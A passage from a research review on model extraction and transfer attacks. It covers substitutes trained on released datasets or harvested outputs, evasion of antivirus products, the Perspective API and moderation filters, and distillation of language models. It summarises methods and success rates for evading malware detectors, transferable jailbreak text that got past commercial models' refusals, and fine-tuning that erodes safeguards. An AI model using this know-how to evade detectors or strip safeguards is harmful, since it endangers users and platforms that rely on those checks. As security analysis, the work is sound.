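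The next table compares attacks on CIFAR-10 models by what the attacker starts with. The results with all the training images come from Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch test, those with a pre-trained generator from Shi and colleagues, and the rest from Kariyappa and colleagues.

| What the attacker has | Queries | Substitute's accuracy | Deployed model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images, without labels | 250 | 87.98% | 95.75% |
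| All training images, without labels | 4,000 | 93.29% | 95.75% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 50,000 | 82.56% | 92.26% |
| Class names and a pre-trained generator | 5,000 | 81.51% | 93.92% |
| 100 training images, altered step by step | 6,400 | 25.11% | 92.26% |
| 100 training images and a new generator | 10 million | about 83% | 92.26% |
| A new generator only | 30 million | 89.85% | 92.26% |

An attacker with all the training images used 4,000 queries to train a substitute 97.4% as accurate as the deployed model. MAZE reached the same relative accuracy without any data, but needed 7,500 times as many queries. This ratio is only a rough guide because the experiments used different networks and training methods. Still, differences other than the data are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

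A hundred real images helped little when the attacker only altered them step by step, as in Papernot and colleagues' method. They helped more when used to guide the generator. Kariyappa and colleagues added a critic, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and also trained the generator to fool it. This cut the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the deployed model's accuracy from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on traffic signs.

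An attacker who has downloaded a published test split can use it to measure the accuracy of each version of the substitute model and keep the best one. This helps in data-free extraction, where the substitute's accuracy rises and falls as the generator changes its images. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* that the attacker can't tell which version is best without in-distribution data.

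### Feature code and splits in EMBER

EMBER is a series of public datasets for training malware detectors, which security researchers first released in 2018 and have extended since. The 2018 edition describes 1.1 million Windows programs. The publishers couldn't release the programs for legal reasons, so they released data about each file, such as its size and the functions it imports, along with code that converts each file's data into 2,381 numbers.

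An attacker can use EMBER's feature-extraction code to compute the same features for Windows programs outside the dataset, so the substitute can take the same input as any detector that uses those features. But the attacker can't query an ordinary detector with the released feature values, because it takes a file as input.

In *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021), Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues used the 2018 edition to study an attacker who knows the features but can't query the detector. They trained the deployed model, a neural network with seven hidden layers, on the 599,718 labelled files in the training split. They trained the substitute, a decision tree, on a random 60% of the 199,800 files in the test split. The two models therefore shared no training files, but all the files came from the same collection. Both models used the same selected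 features and preprocessing.

The attack searched for a short series of permitted changes to each malicious file's recorded features that would make the substitute classify the file as harmless. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go, which tries many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. The search succeeded against the substitute for about 52% of the malware. The researchers then tested the altered records on the deployed model and reported that 8.79% evaded it, compared with 5.26% for random changes.

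The study defines these percentages inconsistently. Its introduction describes the first as a share of the files that had misled the substitute, which would make it about 4.6% of all malware. Random changes misled the substitute for less than 23% of files, so their rate would be about 1.2% of all malware. A figure caption instead describes both percentages as shares of all malware. In that case, about 17% of the search's successes transferred, compared with at least 23% of the random ones. The search would then have helped mainly by misleading the substitute more often.

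Either way, most changes that misled the substitute did not mislead the deployed model. In 71% of the search's successes, changing one yes-or-no feature was enough, which Boutsikas and colleagues think may be a quirk of the decision tree. A tree can base its answer on a single feature, while a neural network usually combines many. The result therefore reflects the poorly matched substitute as much as the separate data. The reported rates may also include malware that the deployed model would have missed unmodified, because the researchers don't report it separately.

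They changed only the feature records and assumed that a real program altered in the same way would still work. They left testing this on working files to later research.

### Dates and evasive files in EMBER2024

The 2024 edition covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. Its feature code produces 2,568 numbers for each Windows program, so a substitute built for the earlier features can't take the new ones as input without conversion. Joyce and colleagues also released 14 trained classifiers, which an attacker could use as ready-made substitutes. The release still leaves out the files, but it identifies each one and includes code that anyone with an access key can use to download them from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products.

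The labels also come from these products. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and harmless if none did after a new scan at least 30 days later. Anyone who trains on the labels is learning from the combined output of deployed systems without querying them. The researchers discarded files they couldn't clearly assign to either class. This makes the labels more reliable, but an attacker could have learned the most about the products' decision boundaries from those doubtful files.

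Joyce and colleagues split the dataset by date, using the 52 weeks from September 24, 2023 for training and the following 12 for testing. Every week contributes the same number of files, so an attacker who knows roughly when a company last trained its detector can choose files from the same period. A baseline detector trained on the training split recognised 94.5% of malware in the test split while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. This suggests that a substitute doesn't become outdated within a few weeks, although the researchers measured the detector's accuracy, not its agreement with any product.

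EMBER2024 also contains a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first and at least five detected later. The baseline detector did much worse on these files. Given a random malicious file and a random harmless one from the test split, it scored the harmless one as more suspicious at most 0.5% of the time. When the malicious file came from the challenge set instead, the rate was 4.6%. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, so their age doesn't explain the difference.

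The challenge set gives an attacker real files that once got past the products, though the products have since begun detecting them. It is less useful for training a substitute to imitate the products, because its labels record their later verdicts. A substitute that learned these labels would detect files that the products originally let through. It would become more accurate but agree less with the products' first response, which is what matters to someone releasing new malware.

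## Tests against deployed systems

A commercial product may combine several detectors, learn from private data and change without notice, all of which make it harder to copy or mislead than a model trained for an experiment. Mao and colleagues found low success rates for attacks on commercial image services, which is consistent with this.

### Copying antivirus products

Antivirus companies set the detection threshold so that their product flags very few harmless files, because customers won't keep a product that blocks their working programs. A substitute model has to be accurate at the same strict threshold, which is harder than separating most malware from most harmless files.

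In their 2022 paper *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Maria Rigaki and Sebastian Garcia used model extraction to create substitutes for public malware classifiers and commercial antivirus products. The substitutes for the public classifiers reached up to 99% agreement with them, using less than 4% as much training data as the owners had used. The substitutes for the antivirus products also reached up to 99% agreement, with fewer than 4,000 queries.

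Rigaki and Garcia then altered malware until the substitute classified it as benign, and submitted it to the target. Some of these files evaded detection, but fewer than when the researchers tested their changes directly on the target. An attacker might still prefer the substitute, because testing every change on the product is slow, and an internet-connected product can alert its maker.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Black Box* that high agreement between a substitute and an antivirus product doesn't guarantee evasion, because most antivirus verdicts depend on small, specific parts of a file. A substitute trained only on the verdicts can classify ordinary files correctly from their general appearance without learning which parts determine the product's verdict. When an attacker alters a file, the two models may then classify it differently.

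The researchers trained their own substitute models on the verdicts of 11 products and on estimates of which parts of each file had decided the verdict. They used 241,070 programs, half of them malicious. Two public datasets, BODMAS and SOREL-20M, supplied 75% of the malicious files. The researchers had to collect the harmless programs themselves because copyright keeps most of them out of public datasets. Finding the decisive parts took an average of 67 queries per file, or at least 8 million in total.

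The substitutes agreed with the products on 97.43% of files, and agreement fell by only 1.59% over seven months. Malware that the researchers altered using the substitutes evaded the products in 83.78% of attempts, while methods without this extra information did much worse.

The agreement figure is weak evidence of how closely the substitutes copied the products. The test files were known malware and ordinary commercial or system programs, which any good detector should tell apart. If a product and an unrelated detector were each right about 98% of the files, they would agree on at least 96%. The evasion result is stronger evidence, but it covers only the products' static checks, which examine a file without running it. It also excludes files larger than 1 MB and the roughly 7% of malware whose detection depended on many parts of the file.

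### EMBER and commercial detectors

The public EMBER classifier is much easier to evade than leading commercial products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five automatic tools in six configurations to alter files from RawMal-TF, a public collection of real malware. They kept at most one altered version of each file, generally the one that a classifier trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER scored as least suspicious.

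| | Malware grouped by family | Malware grouped by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Originals that EMBER detected | 18,750 (42%) | 25,204 (73%) |
| Share of these that evaded EMBER after alteration | 98.4% | 92.2% |

These rates don't measure transfer, because anyone can download the EMBER classifier and three of the six configurations tested their changes on it directly. The researchers also chose the best result from several tools. EMBER was a weak detector for these files and missed 58% of the first group even when they were unaltered. The newer EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6% of the same unaltered files, and tools that attacked it directly succeeded much less often.

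Košťál and Jureček also submitted files to VirusTotal. Some of its antivirus engines missed many of the altered files, but most of the ten leading products they selected performed well. Tools that had targeted EMBER were generally less effective against commercial products than tools that had targeted other classifiers.

Earlier results that Košťál and Jureček cite show the same gap. One tool trained to evade EMBER succeeded 53.84% of the time against it, but 2.31% on average against commercial products. Random changes evaded the products 11.65% of the time. In an older experiment on one malware collection, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after learned changes, and to 16 after random ones. In these tests, training against an academic model did not help the tools evade products and may have hindered them.

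Success rates also vary widely between commercial products. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) reports success rates from 11.29% against one antivirus product to 70.63% against another in a test with 1,000 malicious files.

The VirusTotal results have two limitations. Companies may configure their engines differently on VirusTotal than in the products they sell, for example by leaving out checks that run in the cloud. Košťál and Jureček also didn't test whether the altered programs still worked, so some apparent successes may be broken files that could no longer do harm.

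### Jigsaw's comments and the Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, published labelled comments and also ran a commercial-scale comment filter, the Perspective API, so researchers can compare the released data with a related product. Perspective scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners used it, almost two billion times a day.

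Jigsaw's *Research* describes the company's main releases, which are about 160,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw also published labels that a model, rather than people, assigned to about 95 million Wikipedia comments.

The released labels are close to Perspective's. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Perspective scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. According to TensorFlow, the Wikipedia set has five of these labels, plus "obscenity" in place of "profanity". It has no label for sexually explicit content. Civil Comments has seven labels, and TensorFlow gives each as the fraction of annotators who chose it. Without querying Perspective, an attacker can use these fractions to train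 a substitute that returns scores.

The released labels may be a better guide to the model's behavior than Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas the annotation scheme required only one of the two. A substitute trained on the labels would learn this broader rule, as Perspective presumably did.

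The data overlap is smaller, at least for newer versions of the service. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 38 million private records drawn from the service's own traffic and labelled by human annotators. Jigsaw's two main releases contain about 2.2 million comments, so they could make up at most 6% of that training set. Jigsaw launched this model for ten new languages in December 2021 and kept English on an older system for the time being. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that datasets like Civil Comments underpin Perspective, so the overlap may have been larger for the older English model.

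Even with little overlap, the released comments are enough to train an accurate classifier. Lees and colleagues trained mT5, a public language model, on the released English comments and their translations. On a public test set in several languages, it scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 92.4% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the older Perspective models. The comparison isn't exact, because Perspective's figure leaves out Turkish, which the service didn't support. Both figures also measure accuracy, not agreement between the classifiers, so mT5 may still have disagreed with Perspective on many comments.

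A substitute may also become outdated when the owner retrains the product. Hartmann and colleagues describe earlier researchers who rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Jigsaw had made such changes without publishing version numbers, so an attacker would have had to keep querying the service to notice them.

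Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw would accept no new access requests after February. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but not the texts themselves. Someone who obtains the texts could train a substitute on these scores after the service closes, but its adversarial examples would no longer have a deployed model to mislead.

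### Attacks on Perspective

Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, was easy to mislead with queries alone. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine abusive phrases by hand on the service's public demonstration page. Their edits lowered the toxicity scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Nine phrases are too few to estimate a general success rate, and the researchers used neither released data nor a substitute model.

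Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, used Jigsaw's published test sets to study the opposite error, in which Perspective labels acceptable text as toxic. They created two sets of sentences, one of 418 and one of 382, by negating the abusive words so that an insult became a denial of one. They found that Perspective had improved little at recognising this kind of negation since Hosseini and colleagues first tested it. They used the released sentences only as a source of inputs, and used Perspective's own scores to help choose which words to negate.

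Alexiou and Mertoguno also describe an earlier attack in which Jain and colleagues did use a substitute. They sent unlabelled Facebook text to Perspective, trained a neural network on the scores Perspective returned, and used this network to compute adversarial examples. None of these three studies trained a substitute on Jigsaw's published labels and measured how often its adversarial examples misled Perspective.

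### TaeBench and moderation systems

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on published labels, then tested adversarial examples made against them on other moderation systems. They trained two small language models on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and one on a public collection of offensive tweets. Running 25 attack methods against the three models produced 936,742 altered texts. The researchers removed duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, which left 264,672.

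The tests covered four systems and used 38,539 altered Jigsaw comments, 15,989 altered tweets, and 1,575 harmless comments altered to make the substitutes classify them as toxic. Of the four systems, only OpenAI's moderation service is a commercial product in its own right. Llama Guard and detoxify are public models, and NeMo Guardrails is open software that relied on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in these tests.

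| System | Toxic comments missed | Toxic tweets missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| detoxify | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% |

Attacks succeeded most often against Llama Guard (77%), which also flagged the fewest harmless comments. This suggests that it has a higher threshold for labeling text toxic. Llama Guard follows a written policy about unsafe content, and ordinary rudeness may not violate it. NeMo Guardrails, by contrast, missed few toxic comments but flagged most of the harmless ones. Some of the apparent difference in robustness therefore reflects the systems' different thresholds.

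Part of each error rate also comes from altered texts that are not toxic. When people checked a random sample of 200 after filtering, they judged 94.2% to be toxic. A perfect detector would therefore appear to miss about 6% of the examples, which could account for most of the 7% to 9% that NeMo Guardrails missed. But Zhu and colleagues found that the systems missed more of the altered Jigsaw comments than of the originals, so the attack had some effect.

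The effect was larger on a model resembling the substitutes. The researchers had used DistilBERT, a small language model, for both Jigsaw substitutes. When they trained another DistilBERT on Jigsaw's data, it missed 75.0% of the altered comments, while OpenAI's service missed less than a third as many. Data overlap doesn't fully explain these results, because detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's releases and still missed far fewer than Llama Guard.

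Zhu and colleagues used an early version of Llama Guard and an OpenAI moderation model that the company has since replaced, so the figures may not apply to current versions. They did not test Perspective.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Researchers have often attacked traffic-sign classifiers trained on public photographs. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they didn't generalise to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

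One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they recognise a sign, store the result until the car has passed the sign's location, even if the camera can no longer detect the sign. Laboratory classifiers usually process each image separately. To hide a sign from a system with memory, an attack has to work throughout the car's approach.

Suppose an attack hides the sign in each camera image with probability $q$, and the car takes $n$ images. If the images were independent and a single recognition were enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack would succeed with probability

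$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = q^n$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $n = 50$, this is only 7.7%, although the attack works on 95% of single images. Memory can instead help an attacker who wants the car to recognize a sign that isn't there. An attack that succeeds on only 5% of images would then produce at least one false recognition in 92.3% of approaches.

Real images from the same approach resemble one another, so their errors are not independent, and a product may require several recognitions before it accepts the result. The example still shows why a success rate for single images can't predict what a car will do. Wang and colleagues proposed measures that take the memory into account, and some conclusions of earlier studies no longer held under these measures.

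### Deepfake detectors from one public challenge

*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, a 2021 paper by Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, describes attacks under conditions more favourable to the attacker. A deepfake is a video or image in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. Facebook had published a large collection of real and manipulated videos for the DeepFake Detection Challenge, and the researchers attacked the winning entries.

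Adversarial examples made using one detector often fooled others, and the researchers found ways to increase this transfer. They also computed universal perturbations, which are patterns that each work on many videos. One attacker could make such a pattern and share it with people who have no substitute model of their own.

All the detectors were trained on the same challenge data to separate the same two classes. This is close to the best case for an attacker who trains a substitute on a public dataset, and it is realistic if a company adopts a winning entry with little change. A platform that retrains the detector on its own private videos, or combines it with other checks, might be harder to mislead. The study tested competition entries, so it doesn't measure how much these changes would help.

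### Translation services and an email filter

Translation services return whole sentences, which give an attacker much more information per query than a label would. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song sent public text in one language to Google, Bing and Systran and trained substitutes on the translations. The substitutes scored within 0.6 points of the services on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

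Wallace and colleagues then used the substitutes to find inputs that made the commercial services mistranslate or leave out part of a sentence. The BLEU result shows that the substitutes translated about as well as the services. It does not measure how closely their outputs matched, but the transfer of errors suggests that the substitutes also shared some of the services' particular weaknesses.

Proofpoint Email Protection, an email filter, wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them without a query interface. Security researchers collected these scores, trained a substitute model on them and used it to work out which features of an email led to a better score. A public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. The entry describes how an attacker could use such a substitute to get malicious emails delivered, but it doesn't document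 a criminal attack.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also includes a 2020 exercise by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Its researchers wanted to evade a detector for the network traffic between malware and the people who control it. They built a model from a published research design, trained it on data similar to the production detector's training data, and altered malicious traffic until the model classified it as harmless. Because they adjusted the traffic by querying their own model, the exercise is weaker evidence about the production detector. The researchers also knew more about the company's data than most outsiders would.

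### Released data and harvested answers

Academic or commercial researchers ran all of these tests. None involved a criminal using a substitute trained on a released dataset against a product, although such an attacker would have little reason to publish the method. The table shows which tests used published labels or similar data and which used the deployed model's own outputs.

| Test | What the substitute learned from | Target |
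|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and Garcia | Antivirus verdicts | Commercial products |
| Yang and colleagues | Antivirus verdicts, mostly on public malware | 11 commercial products |
| Jain and colleagues | Perspective's scores | Perspective |
| Zhu and colleagues | Published labels | One commercial service and three other systems |
| Wang and colleagues | Public road-sign images | Commercial cars |
| Neekhara and colleagues | A public challenge dataset | Competition entries |
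| Wallace and colleagues | Translations from the services | Three commercial services |
| Proofpoint case | Scores in email headers | A commercial email filter |
| Palo Alto Networks | Data similar to the company's own | A model the team had built |

Attackers who had the deployed model's answers made the closest copies of commercial systems. Attacks that used substitutes trained only on public data gave weaker or less consistent results. But the studies measured different things: mostly agreement with the product for antivirus, output quality for translation, and successful attacks for moderation and traffic signs. Rigaki and Garcia's lower evasion rates show that even a substitute with 99% agreement is less useful than direct access to the product.

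## Released collections of language-model outputs

A language model produces whole texts, which its users can save and publish. Once someone publishes the prompts and answers, anyone else can train a substitute model on them without contacting the provider, the company that runs the original model. The provider sees traffic only from the person who collected the answers, and may have since replaced the version that produced them.

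### Training on recorded answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To train a substitute $g_\theta$ on a recorded answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, the attacker minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln g_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is small if the substitute gave a high probability to the token that the deployed model wrote. This is the earlier extraction objective, with the recorded token in place of the scores. A 500-token answer gives the substitute 500 predictions to learn from.

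An attacker still learns less from text than from the full probabilities. Suppose an answer begins "This comment is", and the deployed model gives "rude" a probability of 0.6, "unkind" 0.3 and "fine" 0.1. An attacker who saw these numbers could train the substitute to match all three. The published text contains only the word the model picked, and the training loss is lowest when the substitute gives that word a probability of 1, as with a top label.

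If a collection had many answers to the same prompt, "unkind" would appear in about 30% of them, and the average loss would approach the loss computed from the full probabilities. Estimating that 30% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes $0.3 \times 0.7 / 0.05^2 = 84$ answers. Public collections seldom contain that many for one prompt, so the substitute model has to learn the alternatives from similar passages elsewhere.

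Plain text is more practical than probabilities because an attacker can use it to train any language model. Two models often split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare directly.

### From Alpaca to reasoning traces

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca in March 2023. They started from 175 human-written tasks, spent under $500 to have an OpenAI model generate 52,000 instructions with answers, and trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. They noted that OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

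ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers who built Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on about 70,000 of these conversations, and other people circulated their own copies of the collection. People probably posted the conversations they found most impressive, so the collection is unlikely to be a fair sample of ChatGPT's answers.

Two larger collections came from free chat services run by researchers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a site where visitors could talk to 25 different models. The most common was Vicuna, which was itself trained on ChatGPT conversations, so much of the collection reflects ChatGPT's outputs only indirectly. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave users free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations published. *WildChat* contains a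 million conversations, with more than 2.5 million exchanges in total.

Since 2025 many new collections have contained reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. A trace for $17 \times 24$ contains the steps $17 \times 20 = 340$, $17 \times 4 = 68$ and $340 + 68 = 408$, rather than just the answer, so the substitute can learn a method that works on other numbers. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) released 1,000 such traces, and *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) released 1.2 million.

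| Collection | Size | Source of the answers | Terms of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 answers | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Non-commercial use only |
| ShareGPT copies | Tens of thousands of conversations | ChatGPT | No common licence |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 25 models | Users accept a special agreement |
| WildChat | 1 million conversations | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | At first restricted, later an open data licence |
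| s1K | 1,000 traces | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Open licence |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million traces | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Open licence |

An open licence from a dataset's publisher doesn't settle whether the model's provider allows the use. The provider's terms bind the account holder, but it is much less clear whether they also bind someone who later downloads the outputs. This is less of a problem with models whose owners permit distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that expressly allows it.

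### Style and knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT, using its outputs, including conversations from ShareGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and skill, however, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original base model and ChatGPT. The copies had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

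The researchers also tried training on a single task. They used ChatGPT to generate a small set of factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a public test built from people's web searches. The table shows how the 13-billion-parameter model did on Natural Questions itself.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20% |
| Trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 15% |
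| Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% |

Broad imitation made the model worse at this task, but narrow imitation closed more than half of the gap. Adding more broad conversations improved the test scores only a little, much less than starting from a larger base model did. A general chat log is therefore a poor way for an attacker to copy everything a model knows, but a collection that covers one task well can still be useful for that task.

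### A thousand traces

The work on reasoning traces seems at first to contradict this. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on their 1,000 traces. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The result in the last row of the table also uses a technique that makes the model reason for longer before it answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
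|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After training, with longer thinking | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. Training on the full pool of 59,000 traces gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than training on the chosen 1,000. Training on 1,000 traces picked at random gave 36.7%.

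Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *LIMO*. After training on 817 examples, the same Qwen model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. They measured its AIME score before this training as 16.5%, ten points below the figure from Muennighoff and colleagues, which shows how much these results depend on how researchers run the test. They argue that the base model had already learned the mathematics and only learned from the examples how to use it.

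That would reconcile the old result with the new ones. Gudibande and colleagues started from much weaker base models and tested broad knowledge, which a few thousand answers can't supply. The later studies started from a strong model and tested mathematics, which the traces covered directly. The table fits this explanation, since the AIME score rose by 23 points and the score on GPQA, which requires more factual knowledge, rose by less than 8. Part of the gain in mathematics may be less impressive than it looks, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 after the 2024 competition and could have trained it on the problems.

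A bigger collection can still help a smaller model. Guha and colleagues used their 1.2 million traces to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better source of traces than DeepSeek's R1, although R1 was the stronger model. An attacker therefore doesn't always need answers from the best model, and some good sources are openly licensed.

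These studies measure task accuracy, not agreement with the source.

### Shared weaknesses

Attacks on the models' refusals provide some evidence about shared weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models, mainly Vicuna, to compute adversarial text, then tested it on commercial models. It got past the refusals of GPT-3.5 in up to 87.9% of cases, GPT-4 in 53.6%, Google's PaLM 2 in 66% and Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2.1%.

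The researchers suggested that the attack worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The results only partly support this, because the attack was more successful against PaLM 2, which had no such link to Vicuna, than against GPT-4. A cleaner test would compare two substitute models that differ only in which model's outputs they were trained on.

### Whether safeguards carry over

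Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. OpenAI made a similar argument in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's post doesn't test the claim, but earlier experiments are relevant to it.

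A copy trained on a model's outputs can learn to refuse requests if the collection includes refusals, but it can't learn safeguards that run as separate programs to check the model's inputs and outputs. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies of ChatGPT wrote less toxic text than the base models, so the copies had picked up some of ChatGPT's caution along with its style.

Training a substitute on harmless answers can also weaken its existing safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, after removing the dataset's few safety-related examples. The share of harmful requests that the model answered in a seriously harmful way rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues also found that models distilled from R1's reasoning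 traces were less safe than the models they had started from.

A substitute model can occasionally pick up traits that are not visible in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, compared with 12% before this training. This happened only when both models came from the same or closely matched base models, a condition that a competitor's substitute normally wouldn't meet.

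Anthropic's claim is plausible for a developer who filters out refusals or adds no safety training, but the loss isn't inevitable, because the developer decides which answers to keep and what further training to add.

### The allegations of 2026

People can obtain a published collection without hiding how they will use it. The accusations that American companies and agencies made in 2026 instead concern the covert collection of answers from the providers' own services.

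On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It described distillation itself as a legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

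OpenAI and Google had raised similar complaints earlier that month. In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. In an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

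The figures grew over the summer. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 accounts, according to RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, which cites The Washington Post. On September 10, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which named seven laboratories in all, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table gives the counts Anthropic attributed to individual laboratories.

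| Laboratory | Announced in | Exchanges with Claude | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | none |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | none |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | none |
| Alibaba | June | about 28.8 million | none |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
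| Zhipu (Z.AI) | September | over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two totals for Alibaba may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The larger total is about 60 times the number of exchanges in WildChat. But the work with 1,000 traces suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a laboratory gained. Just Security also notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved the resulting model.

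In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

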